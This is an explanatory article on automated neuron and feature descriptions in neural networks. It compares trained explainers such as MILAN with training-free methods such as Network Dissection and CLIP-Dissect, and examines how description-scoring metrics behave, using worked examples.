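# Automated descriptions of neurons: training an explainer versus using general-purpose models

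## What a neuron description is, and where training can enter

An artificial neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. For each input the network processes, a neuron receives numbers from the previous layer and outputs a number called its activation. Training, rather than engineers, determines what each neuron responds to, and nobody can read the resulting weights directly. People who want to understand a network, for example to find a hidden bias or trace an error, therefore often start by asking what makes its individual neurons activate.

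A neuron description explains in words what makes a neuron activate. Writing one by hand is slow. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that an expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. They were studying Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons of the relevant kind, so describing them all at that pace would take about 27,500 hours. This is why researchers are interested in having a machine write the descriptions.

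### Two neurons

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), give the example of a neuron in a network that classifies pictures of scenes. The neuron fires on patches of grass only when animals are nearby.

The network is convolutional, meaning that it slides the same small filters across the whole picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position. Researchers conventionally call the whole grid (a "channel") one neuron, and when they need a single activation for a picture, they usually average the grid.

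To find out about the grass, one runs a large collection of pictures through the network and records the neuron's activations. That collection is the probing dataset, and the inputs on which the neuron is most active are its exemplars. If f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, the exemplar set is

E_i = { x : f_i(x) > η_i }

for some threshold η_i. In practice Hernandez and colleagues keep the 15 pictures with the strongest activations and mark the regions where the neuron fired. The choice of probing dataset matters a good deal here. A collection of city streets has no cows on grass in it, and would give a quite different idea of the same neuron.

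In a language model the inputs are texts, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has an activation at every token. Neuron 8883 in layer 31 of Llama is one of the cases that Choi and colleagues present. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report closed as "NOTABUG", an Italian sentence about black holes and a Russian one about data sets. Their subjects are unrelated, but they all contain the letters "ab" in Latin or Cyrillic script, in the words "ABLE", "NOTABUG", "stabilito" and "наборов".

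In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be positive or negative. Choi and colleagues therefore collect two sets of exemplars per neuron, one for each sign, and describe each set separately. For example, one neuron's activation is positive on mentions of the east and negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

Descriptions of this sort cover what makes a neuron fire, but not how the neuron then affects the network's output. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a real case in Llama. One neuron pushes the output towards "John" in text about both the password cracker John the Ripper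 and John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automated description from Choi and colleagues does not mention "John".

### Collecting, proposing, selecting

Most methods collect evidence (the exemplars, or activations across the whole probing dataset), propose one or more descriptions, and select the one that fits best.

Neuron 8883 shows why the selection matters, since a pipeline that stopped at its first proposal could easily have given it a worthless description. Choi and colleagues showed the neuron's exemplars to a language model, sampled several candidate descriptions, and scored each by how closely the activations it implied followed the real ones on new text, where 1 is perfect. A candidate about technical or context-specific words scored 0.04. One about stability and reliability, a reasonable guess from words like "stable", scored 0.08. "Specific capitalized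 letters" scored 0.28, and a candidate that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

Collecting evidence only requires running the target network, so it needs no new model. For the other two steps, researchers can train a model to propose descriptions, a model to select among them, or both.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the first automated method, did neither. Its descriptions came from a fixed list, and most of the effort went into assembling the labelled images used as evidence. The researchers merged several existing collections into one called Broden, which covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes and 234 parts of objects, along with materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels are assigned pixel by pixel, and a single pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg"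 and "black".

The method then treats each neuron as if it were trying to draw those masks itself. For neuron k it finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the neuron's activation grid to the size of the picture and keeps the positions above that level, which gives a mask M_k(x) for every image x. Finally it compares this mask with the human mask L_c(x) for every concept c, using intersection over union:

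IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Both sums run over the dataset images that have labels of the right category. Suppose a neuron's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, the masks for "lamp" cover 3,000, and 400 pixels lie in both. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11.

Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep the highest-scoring one. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the neuron's mask covers only about 0.5 per cent of all positions. Even if the mask fell entirely inside a concept that fills 5 per cent of the pixels, the score would be roughly 0.1. The neurons showcased on their project page score between 0.058 and 0.293. A different threshold changes how many neurons count as detectors, but the ranking of networks stays stable.

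Anyone can check the method's results, because the score has a plain meaning and no opaque model stands between the neuron and its label. But the method can only use labels from Broden. If a neuron responds to something Broden has no label for, the method must either give it the nearest wrong label or leave it unlabelled. Bau and colleagues tested the labels with paid raters, on neurons that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of human-written ones. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple colours and edges that Broden has few labels for, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. One neuron that a person had labelled "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk" by the method. The method also cannot express a combination such as grass near animals, because every Broden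 label corresponds to a single English word.

### What counts as training

Task-specific training means changing an explainer's weights using examples or rewards made for describing neurons or features. The explainer is the model or pipeline that writes or picks the description. Hernandez and colleagues built MILAN by paying people to describe the exemplars of 20,000 neurons and training a captioning model on those descriptions. This clearly counts as task-specific training, though other cases are harder to classify.

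CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match. OpenAI trained CLIP on huge numbers of pictures paired with text, so that matching pairs would score high and mismatched ones low. That training had nothing to do with describing neurons, and CLIP-Dissect uses the resulting weights as they are, so the method is training-free.

Network Dissection is also training-free, but the term can be misleading here because the method needs people to draw pixel masks, which is the kind of work people hope to avoid by not training. Oikarinen and Weng note that a 2020 version replaces the human masks with the output of a segmentation model (a model that outlines objects in pictures). That version trains nothing specifically to describe neurons, but people still had to label pixels to build the segmentation model, and its vocabulary is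 still limited to those labels.

When Choi and colleagues first asked a general language model for descriptions, they included one worked example in the prompt, consisting of a set of exemplars and their known correct description. The example was made for the task and improved the results, but examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights.

For the selection step in the same pipeline, however, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator, a model that reads a description and predicts the neuron's activations, and used it to choose among the candidates. Because the simulator helps pick the description, it is part of the explainer. A pipeline that includes it has therefore had task-specific training, even when an unmodified model writes all the candidates. A simulator used only to grade finished descriptions would not be part of the explainer.

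Some methods fit a separate regression to each neuron. Linear Explanations, for instance, fits a weighted combination of concepts to predict one neuron's activations. The fitted weights are the description of that neuron and don't help describe others, so this is training in the statistical sense, but it doesn't produce a trained explainer.

An unsupervised method can still involve training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use no human descriptions. They train one language model to put an activation into words and a second to rebuild the activation from those words, and reward the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Their explainer takes a whole vector of activations as input, not a single neuron, but training still changes its weights, using a reward designed for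 describing what is inside a network.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating several advantages as one. A method can be training-free, it can be label-free (nobody has to annotate pictures or neurons for it), it can work without a concept set (the fixed list of words or phrases from which some methods choose), and it can write new sentences. CLIP-Dissect, for example, needs no labeled pictures, but it does need a concept set. The user can supply any list (the default is 20,000 common English words), but the method can return only entries from that list. Oikarinen and Weng describe its concepts as unrestricted, and *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) classes it as "open-vocabulary" alongside MILAN.

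*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which uses existing models to caption the exemplars, summarise the captions and generate test pictures. The method needs no training and no predefined list of concepts.

| Method | Training-free | Label-free | No concept set | Writes new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
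| Network Dissection | Yes | No (pixel masks) | No (Broden's labels) | No |
| MILAN | No | No (human descriptions, for training only) | Yes | Yes |
| CLIP-Dissect | Yes | Yes | No (any word list) | No |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns agree in every row, but they could differ. For example, a method that extracted single words from image captions would need no list but wouldn't write sentences. A method with a yes in all four columns can still write bad descriptions.

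### Neurons and learned features

Much recent work on language models describes something other than neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A short description of such a neuron is bound to be vague or incomplete.

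One popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Each SAE feature is a direction in activation space that typically involves many neurons. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation on every input and therefore has exemplars, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025) show in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that the same procedure can describe both. However, there are far more features to describe. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that one public collection of SAEs, for two fairly small models, would need tens of millions of descriptions.

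The case for abandoning neurons has weakened recently. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons can be described concisely. Network Dissection had provided an early hint of this. When Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them, keeping all the information, the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80 per cent. But SAE features are not random directions, so that experiment doesn't show how neurons compare with them.

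Whichever unit is being described, someone has to choose an explainer for it. Oikarinen and Weng argue for using general models because users can switch to a better one as soon as it appears, whereas improving MILAN requires collecting a new dataset. Choi and colleagues instead trained a small explainer, which outscored GPT-4o-mini, the general model they had started with.

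## How to tell whether a description is right

A comparison of two explainers' scores means little unless the reader knows how the scores are calculated, and researchers have used many different scoring methods. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 18 of these methods, from 19 earlier studies, into one scheme. The scheme uses a table with one row per input and two columns. The first column holds the neuron's activation on the input, a_i, and the second holds a number c_i between 0 and 1 for how well the description fits that input. Each scoring method is a formula that compares the two columns. The values in the second column can come from people, a model or existing labels. The score also depends heavily on which inputs are in the table. They should at least be different from the inputs used to write the description, since a description written from 15 pictures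 will naturally fit those 15.

### A neuron for dogs in snow

Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 images and a neuron fires equally strongly on the 20 that show dogs in snow. In total, 100 of the images show dogs, and 8 of the 20 dogs in snow are huskies. Someone proposes three descriptions: "dogs", "huskies in snow" and "dogs in snow".

Recall is the share of the firing images that the description fits. Precision is the share of the images fitting the description on which the neuron fires. "Dogs" fits all 20 firing images, so its recall is 1, but it also fits 80 images on which the neuron does not fire, so its precision is 20/100, or 0.2. For "huskies in snow" it is the other way round, with a precision of 8/8 and a recall of 8/20. (Some papers treat the neuron as a detector for the concept and swap the two names.)

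The correlation score uses both columns in full:

ρ = Σ (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (n σ_a σ_c)

Here ā and c̄ are the averages of the two columns, σ_a and σ_c their standard deviations, and n the number of inputs. The score is 1 when the columns rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For "dogs", the score is 18,000/42,000, or 0.43.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | Correlation |
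|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| "Huskies in snow" | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| "Dogs in snow" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a concept is rare, the correlation in an all-or-nothing case like this one is close to the square root of precision times recall. A description that is too broad or too narrow therefore lowers the correlation, but the correlation alone doesn't show which error occurred. Nor does the score of 0.63 against 0.43 show that "huskies in snow" is the more useful of the two wrong descriptions. "Dogs" would be more useful to someone who wanted to find every image that could activate the neuron.

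### Similarity to human wording

Hernandez and colleagues evaluated MILAN by comparing its descriptions with ones people had written for the same neurons. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent each word as a vector, then matches the words in one text with the most similar words in the other. A related approach represents each whole text as a single vector (a sentence embedding) and measures the angle between the two vectors.

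Neither calculation uses the neuron's activations. The annotators saw only top exemplars, and if they misunderstood a neuron, a method that makes the same mistake gets a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues also object to the assumption that each neuron has a single correct wording. A polysemantic neuron may have several, and one that responds to a particular graphical pattern may have none.

Similarity to human annotations can be a poor test of a description, as Bai and colleagues found. They used 103 neurons from the image classifier ResNet-152, each with three human annotations from MILAN's dataset, at least two of which were similar. They compared the annotations with the output of MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and their own method, Describe-and-Dissect. As a control, they also gave every neuron the same one-word description, "depictions". On average, the control scored higher than all three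 methods on all three measures of similarity.

| Similarity measure | "Depictions" for every neuron | Best of the three methods | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text embedding | 0.786 | 0.777 | 0.788 |
| mpnet sentence embedding | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.854 | 0.849 | 0.848 |

The proposed explanation is that the human annotations are noisy. Three people looking at the same exemplars often wrote quite different things, so a specific description that matches one person's answer will differ from the other two, while a vague word will be fairly close to all three. The last column supports this, since "depictions" agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with each other on two of the measures.

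Bai and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but it also scored lower than "depictions", except in the last of the four layers, where it was slightly ahead on two of the measures. Noisy annotations may not be the only problem. The average BERTScore in every layer falls between 0.82 and 0.86, whatever text is scored. A measure that gives an empty word and a real description such similar scores would work poorly even with perfect annotations.

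Output neurons make it possible to check descriptions without annotators. An image classifier has one output neuron per class, trained to fire on that class, so the class name can serve as the correct description. Bai and colleagues ran this test on a classifier with 1,000 classes. They left out Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect because a fixed concept set can contain the class names themselves, and picking the answer from a list is easier than writing it. The test still compares one text with another, and the choice of similarity measure still matters. The two remaining methods differed by 0.18 under mpnet and by 0.008 under BERTScore. The larger drawback is that output neurons don't need descriptions, since their classes are already known. People want descriptions of neurons in the hidden layers, and a method that does well on output neurons may do badly on those.

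### Ratings of top exemplars

The most common test for hidden neurons is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. Bai and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 8 cents per task to look at a neuron's ten most activating images, rate four descriptions from 1 to 5, and pick the best one. Three workers judged each neuron. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker had rated another description higher than the one they picked as best.

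Even carefully collected ratings of this kind can only measure recall. In the dogs-in-snow example, the neuron fires equally on all 20 images, so the choice of top images is arbitrary. If the software breaks ties by file order and the dataset groups images by breed, raters who see eight images might see only the eight huskies. "Dogs", "huskies in snow" and "dogs in snow" all fit those eight images, so honest raters would accept all three descriptions. Better raters, or more of them, wouldn't help, because they wouldn't see the images that distinguish the descriptions.

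Researchers keep using recall scores mainly because this method needs labels only for the few images on which the neuron fires strongly. Almost every other score also needs labels for the rest of the dataset.

Even the choice of top images can favor one method over another. In a convolutional network, researchers can rank images by the average or the highest activation in a neuron's grid. Bai and colleagues used the average, as CLIP-Dissect does, and they concede that the highest value would probably have suited MILAN better.

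Top exemplars have also misled people about what a neuron does. Researchers studying the language model BERT found neurons that looked interpretable from their top exemplars in one dataset but seemed to do something completely different in another. People usually conclude that they should use several datasets, but Oikarinen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to looking only at the top exemplars.

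### Predicting the activations

A simulator can predict a neuron's activations from its description, so people don't have to. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, the score was the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the real activations, token by token, on new text. This tests a description on inputs that should not activate the neuron as well as on those that should, and it accounts for both weak and strong activations.

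The score also depends on the simulator. A good description scores poorly if the simulator can't apply it, for instance because the description depends on spelling and the simulator is bad at spelling. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scores based on prediction mix up how good the explanation is with how interpretable the feature is. They were writing about comparing SAEs, but the same problem arises when comparing explainers. A score of 0.3 might be the highest any sentence could get for a messy neuron, so the average scores of two explainers are comparable only if both described the same neurons.

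Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI scored each neuron's description on a small sample, half of it top exemplars and half random text. This kind of sampling can favor descriptions that are too broad. For example, a sample might combine the 20 images on which the dogs-in-snow neuron fires with 20 random others. On average fewer than two of the others will show a dog, but suppose two do. On these 40 images the correlation is 0.90 for "dogs" and 0.50 for "huskies in snow", the reverse of their order on the full dataset, because the sample includes only two of the 80 dog images on which the neuron doesn't fire. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains an earlier finding that some of OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions did rather badly on a measure that combines precision and recall.

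The research group EleutherAI uses two tests for language models that need less compute. In detection, a judge model reads the description and several texts, then predicts which texts activate the neuron or feature. The activating texts come from across the range of activation strengths, not just the top. The judge gives one answer per text instead of a number per token, so the prompts are shorter and a smaller, faster model is enough. In fuzzing, the texts have some tokens marked, and the judge predicts which texts have the marks on the tokens where the neuron or feature activates.

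Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. For a neuron that fires on full stops in legal documents, the description "legal documents" would score very well on detection, because the judge only has to recognise the right texts. It would score worse on fuzzing, because it doesn't identify the full stop as the token to look for.

The results of both tests depend on the mix of examples, as does the correlation on a small sample. On the same 40 images, a judge using the description "dogs" would be right 38 times, and one using "huskies in snow" 28 times. Detection can reveal that a description is too broad only if the description wrongly fits some of the inactive examples. When the neuron rarely activates, twenty random texts may well include no such examples.

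### Generating new inputs

CoSy, a framework by Kopf and colleagues, instead starts from the description and uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of it, 50 in most of their tests. The target network then processes these and a control set of ordinary photographs, and two scores compare the neuron's activations on the two sets. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the share of pairs, each with one generated picture and one control, in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. A useless description scores about 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on generated pictures minus the average on controls, divided by the standard deviation on controls.

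CoSy generates its test pictures from the description instead of taking them from the neuron's exemplars, so a description that merely names something the exemplars share can fail. Generated dogs would mostly stand on grass or carpets, where the dogs-in-snow neuron wouldn't fire, so "dogs" would score badly, as it should. However, "huskies in snow" would get exactly the same score as "dogs in snow", because every generated husky activates the neuron and the procedure doesn't test what else does. CoSy in effect measures precision, so it can miss that a description is too narrow, which is the opposite of the human raters' blind spot.

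Kopf and colleagues checked their method on 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers, scoring the true class name and a randomly chosen one. The true names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and the random ones between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated pictures activated the output neurons only slightly more than real photographs of the same class did. The scores therefore depend on the content of a description, but telling "coffee mug" from a random class is easy, and the test included no near misses like "dogs" for "dogs in snow".

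The score also depends on the image generator. Kopf and colleagues had to vary the wording of the prompt because close-ups worked best for networks trained on objects, while a plain "photo of" worked best for networks trained on scenes. They acknowledge that the generator can have trouble with abstract descriptions such as "white objects". MILAN often produces such descriptions, and they think this contributed to its low scores. They argue that a description should be concrete enough for a person to picture, which is reasonable for late layers but less so for early ones, where a neuron may really respond to white areas.

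### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the husky problem and the dog problem into general tests. Both tests start with a neuron and a description known to fit it, then alter the description's labels in the second column. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give the altered labels a lower score. The researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, and a measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 in over 90 per cent of cases, both on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

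Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The percentages below are for real neurons.

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (ratings of top exemplars) | 99% | 0% | Fails |
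| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | Fails |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Passes |

Most of the failures occur because neurons fire rarely. On idealised neurons that fire on more than a tenth of all inputs, almost every measure except recall detects extra labels. As the neuron fires less often, the failing measures can no longer distinguish the two columns. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the description and the neuron agree, shows why. In the dogs-in-snow dataset, "dogs" has an accuracy of 0.92, while "submarines", which fits none of the images, has 0.98 because it is right about the 980 images on which the neuron doesn't fire. The problem is worse for SAE features,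 because training pushes them to activate rarely.

CoSy also has trouble because it treats all the control photographs as negatives, though some may well show the thing described. Its second column is therefore missing labels from the start, so a measure that overlooks missing labels makes sense for it. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only for precision, getting recall from real images, and combining the two in an F1-score. Alternatively, another model could label all the images, both generated and real.

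Two measures, inverse AUPRC and weighted pointwise mutual information, were borderline. Inverse AUPRC, which swaps the roles of neuron and description in AUPRC, failed only on idealised neurons that fire on about half of all inputs. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use versions of weighted pointwise mutual information to choose their descriptions. This measure adds up how well a description fits the exemplars and subtracts a penalty for also fitting other inputs. Whether it passes depends on the size of the penalty, because broad descriptions score well if the penalty is too small.

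Randomly deleting and adding labels only roughly imitates real mistakes, since people don't confuse dogs with a random set of pictures. The researchers therefore repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also took neurons whose correct concept they knew, mostly output neurons, scored every pairing of neuron and concept, and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. Recall averaged 0.67, and correlation on half top-activating and half random inputs got 0.66. A weakness of cosine similarity is that adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the score.

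Failing either check is a reason not to rely on a measure alone, though passing both doesn't make it good. Network Dissection's intersection over union passes both. The results counted against a measure the researchers had used in their own earlier work. Oikarinen and Weng had used ratings of top exemplars to support CLIP-Dissect, and the university group of all three researchers had done the same for Describe-and-Dissect.

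### Asking people about more than the top exemplars

Correlation would be a better basis for a human study than recall, but it requires labels for the whole dataset. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that labelling 50,000 images for one description of one neuron would cost about $600. They reduced this cost by choosing carefully which images to label and making better use of each rating.

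Paying raters to label a uniform sample wastes most of the money. If they label 90 of the 1,000 images in the dogs-in-snow dataset, the neuron will fire on fewer than two of them on average. Importance sampling picks informative images more often, then corrects for the uneven sampling. Ideally, the researchers would draw each image with a probability proportional to the size of its term in the correlation formula, |(a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄)|. They know the activations a_i, but not the labels c_i, which they are paying raters to provide. So they first use SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text much as CLIP does, to estimate the labels. They draw 80 per cent of the sample using these estimates and the other 20 per cent uniformly, in case SigLIP is wrong.

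Each image then gets the weight p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is the probability with which it was drawn. OpenAI's mixture of top and random inputs lacked this correction. In the 40-image sample above, the 20 random images represent 980, so each should count 49 times. With those weights, the correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.39 for "dogs" and rises from 0.50 to 0.63 for "huskies in snow". Both are now close to their values on the full dataset, and "huskies in snow" correctly scores higher than "dogs".

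The ratings are unreliable. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that Mechanical Turk workers get about 23 per cent of their yes-or-no judgements wrong. When a concept is rare, false positives can then far outnumber true ones. A single rater would wrongly accept about 225 of the 980 images without a dog in snow, and correctly accept only about 15 images with one. As a result, even the perfect description, "dogs in snow", would have a correlation of about 0.18.

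The remedy is to pool several ratings using Bayes' rule:

P(present | ratings) = p L₁ / (p L₁ + (1 − p) L₀)

Here p is the probability, before anyone has looked, that the image shows the concept. L₁ is the probability of getting these ratings if it does, and L₀ the probability of getting them if it doesn't. Suppose p is 0.05 and two of three raters say yes. A majority vote would count the concept as present, but the formula gives a probability of only 0.15, because when a concept is rare, two raters are more likely to be mistaken than the concept is to be present. If all three say yes, the probability is 0.66. The prior p can be the same for every image, or SigLIP can estimate it for each one. With a prior of 0.6 from SigLIP, two yes votes out of three give a probability of 0.83.

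The researchers tested this on ten neurons, with nine raters for each of 600 images per neuron, and treated the dataset's class labels as the truth. Sampling and pooling together worked far better than either alone.

They then used the two techniques to compare five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, for a total of 1,000 pairs of neuron and description. In the first version of the study, two raters judged 90 images per pair at 0.4 cents a judgement, or 72 cents a pair. The whole study cost $720, against an estimated $108,000 without the new techniques, based on a roughly thirtyfold saving from sampling and a fivefold saving from pooling. In the published version, those savings are smaller, at about thirteenfold and threefold. That version uses three raters and 180 images per pair, and cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

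Using SigLIP for the prior gives the lowest error, but the final labels then depend partly on a model's predictions. One of the five methods, a one-concept version of Linear Explanations, also uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so the prior could bias the result towards that method. Using the same prior for every image avoids this but makes the scores noisier. SigLIP can also replace the human raters entirely, and *Beyond Top Activations* reports an error only about 15 per cent higher than in the human study.

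## The case for training a captioner: MILAN

Image captioning models already existed when Hernandez and colleagues built MILAN. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* argues for training a new one because neuron descriptions differ from ordinary captions. Captioning datasets such as MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions pair a single picture with a sentence about the whole scene, for example "a farmer feeding cows beside a barn". A neuron description has to cover many pictures at once, ignore everything outside the regions where the neuron fired, and name what those regions share, which may be an edge, a colour or a position rather than an object. A model trained only on scene captions has not been trained to do this. The paper cites an earlier attempt by Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), who used an off-the-shelf captioner to name clusters of similar images, but the resulting descriptions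 missed low-level visual similarities.

A longer list of concepts would not have solved the problem either. People inspecting neurons by hand had found some that respond to orientation, lighting or spatial relations, and a fixed list can't reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that they needed to collect suitable examples and train a model on them.

### Sixty thousand descriptions

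The 20,000 neurons came from seven networks. The image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN each came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet (mostly pictures of objects) and one on Places365 (pictures of scenes). The seventh network was DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 15 exemplars for each neuron, with a mask highlighting the regions where the neuron fired, and summarised everything in those regions in one sentence. They were warned in the instructions that the regions might show several different things. Three people described each neuron, producing about 60,000 descriptions in total. At 8 cents per description, the workers' pay came to a little under $5,000.

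The answers are quite unlike scene captions. For one ResNet neuron the three workers wrote "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other". For another they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The average agreement between annotators, measured by BERTScore, was between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the network. (These figures look far lower than the 0.82 to 0.86 in Bai and colleagues' tests, probably because the two groups used different scales. The BERTScore software has an option that rescales results so that unrelated sentences score about 0.)

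### The captioner

MILAN's captioner adapts Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model that describes one picture by drawing on different parts of it for each word. MILAN uses the 15 exemplars in place of those parts. It runs each exemplar through an existing image classifier, ResNet-101, with the classifier's weights unchanged. It takes features from five depths, from early layers that respond to edges and colours to late ones that respond to objects, and sums those inside the mask at each depth. This gives one vector per exemplar. A small recurrent network, the only part that learns from the annotations, then generates the description word by word and can weight some exemplars more than others for each word.

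The captioner estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person shown the exemplars E would write the description d. Picking the most probable description tends to produce generic descriptions. People are likely to write "animals" about the neuron that fires on grass near animals, but they would also write it about many other neurons. MILAN therefore also uses a small language model, trained only on the text of the annotations, to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would write d regardless of the exemplars.

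The difference log p(d | E) − log p(d) is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the exemplars. It measures how much more likely the exemplars make the description than it was already. MILAN uses a weakened version:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Description | log p(d) given the exemplars | log p(d) for any neuron | Score with weight 0.2 | Score with weight 1 |
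|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animals" | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| "Grass near animals" | −2.6 | −9.0 | −0.8 | 6.4 |
| "Grass animal beside" | −12.0 | −25.0 | −7.0 | 13.0 |

On its own, the captioner would output "animals", to which it assigns about 1.8 times the probability of "grass near animals". But "animals" is a common description, so subtracting p(d) adds only 0.6 to its score. The longer phrase is rare and gains 1.8, which gives it the higher final score. Part of this gain comes from length, since every extra word makes a phrase less probable and the subtraction partly offsets that.

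The last column shows why the weight is so small. With full subtraction, the garbled third phrase scores highest because almost nobody would write it. Hernandez and colleagues found that the unweighted formula tends to produce disfluent text, since it penalises ordinary words like "the". They also limit the choice to 50 candidates to which the captioner assigns high probability. They find these with beam search, which builds many descriptions in parallel, one word at a time, and keeps the most probable.

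The subtraction makes descriptions more specific using only word statistics. MILAN never uses pictures on which the neuron doesn't fire. It chooses "grass near animals" because people seldom write that phrase, without checking whether the neuron also fires on empty grass. This can backfire. If all eight huskies ended up among the exemplars of the dogs-in-snow neuron, the subtraction would favour the rarer phrase "huskies in snow" over the correct "dogs in snow".

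### Tests on unseen neurons

A trained explainer is only useful if it works on neurons that nobody has annotated. In the main test, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on six of the seven networks and compared its descriptions of neurons in the remaining network with the human annotations. They repeated this for four networks and ran three other methods on the same neurons. One was Compositional Explanations, a 2020 method by Mu and Andreas that extends Network Dissection by joining labels with "and", "or" and "not". The table gives BERTScores.

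| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Plain captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN comes first every time. The "plain captioning" column is MILAN's own captioner, trained on the same annotations but without the subtraction of p(d), so the comparison shows that the subtraction helps, by between 0.01 and 0.08. It does not show how well an ordinary captioner trained on scene captions would have done, which is what the original argument was about.

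The margin over the two older methods is also hard to interpret. MILAN learned from descriptions written by the same pool of annotators who wrote the reference answers, while Network Dissection returns single words and Compositional Explanations returns logical formulas. A formula can describe a neuron correctly without resembling a sentence a person would write. Hernandez and colleagues also attribute the very low scores of Compositional Explanations to its vocabulary, which was smaller than Network Dissection's, and its tendency to produce overly complex formulas.

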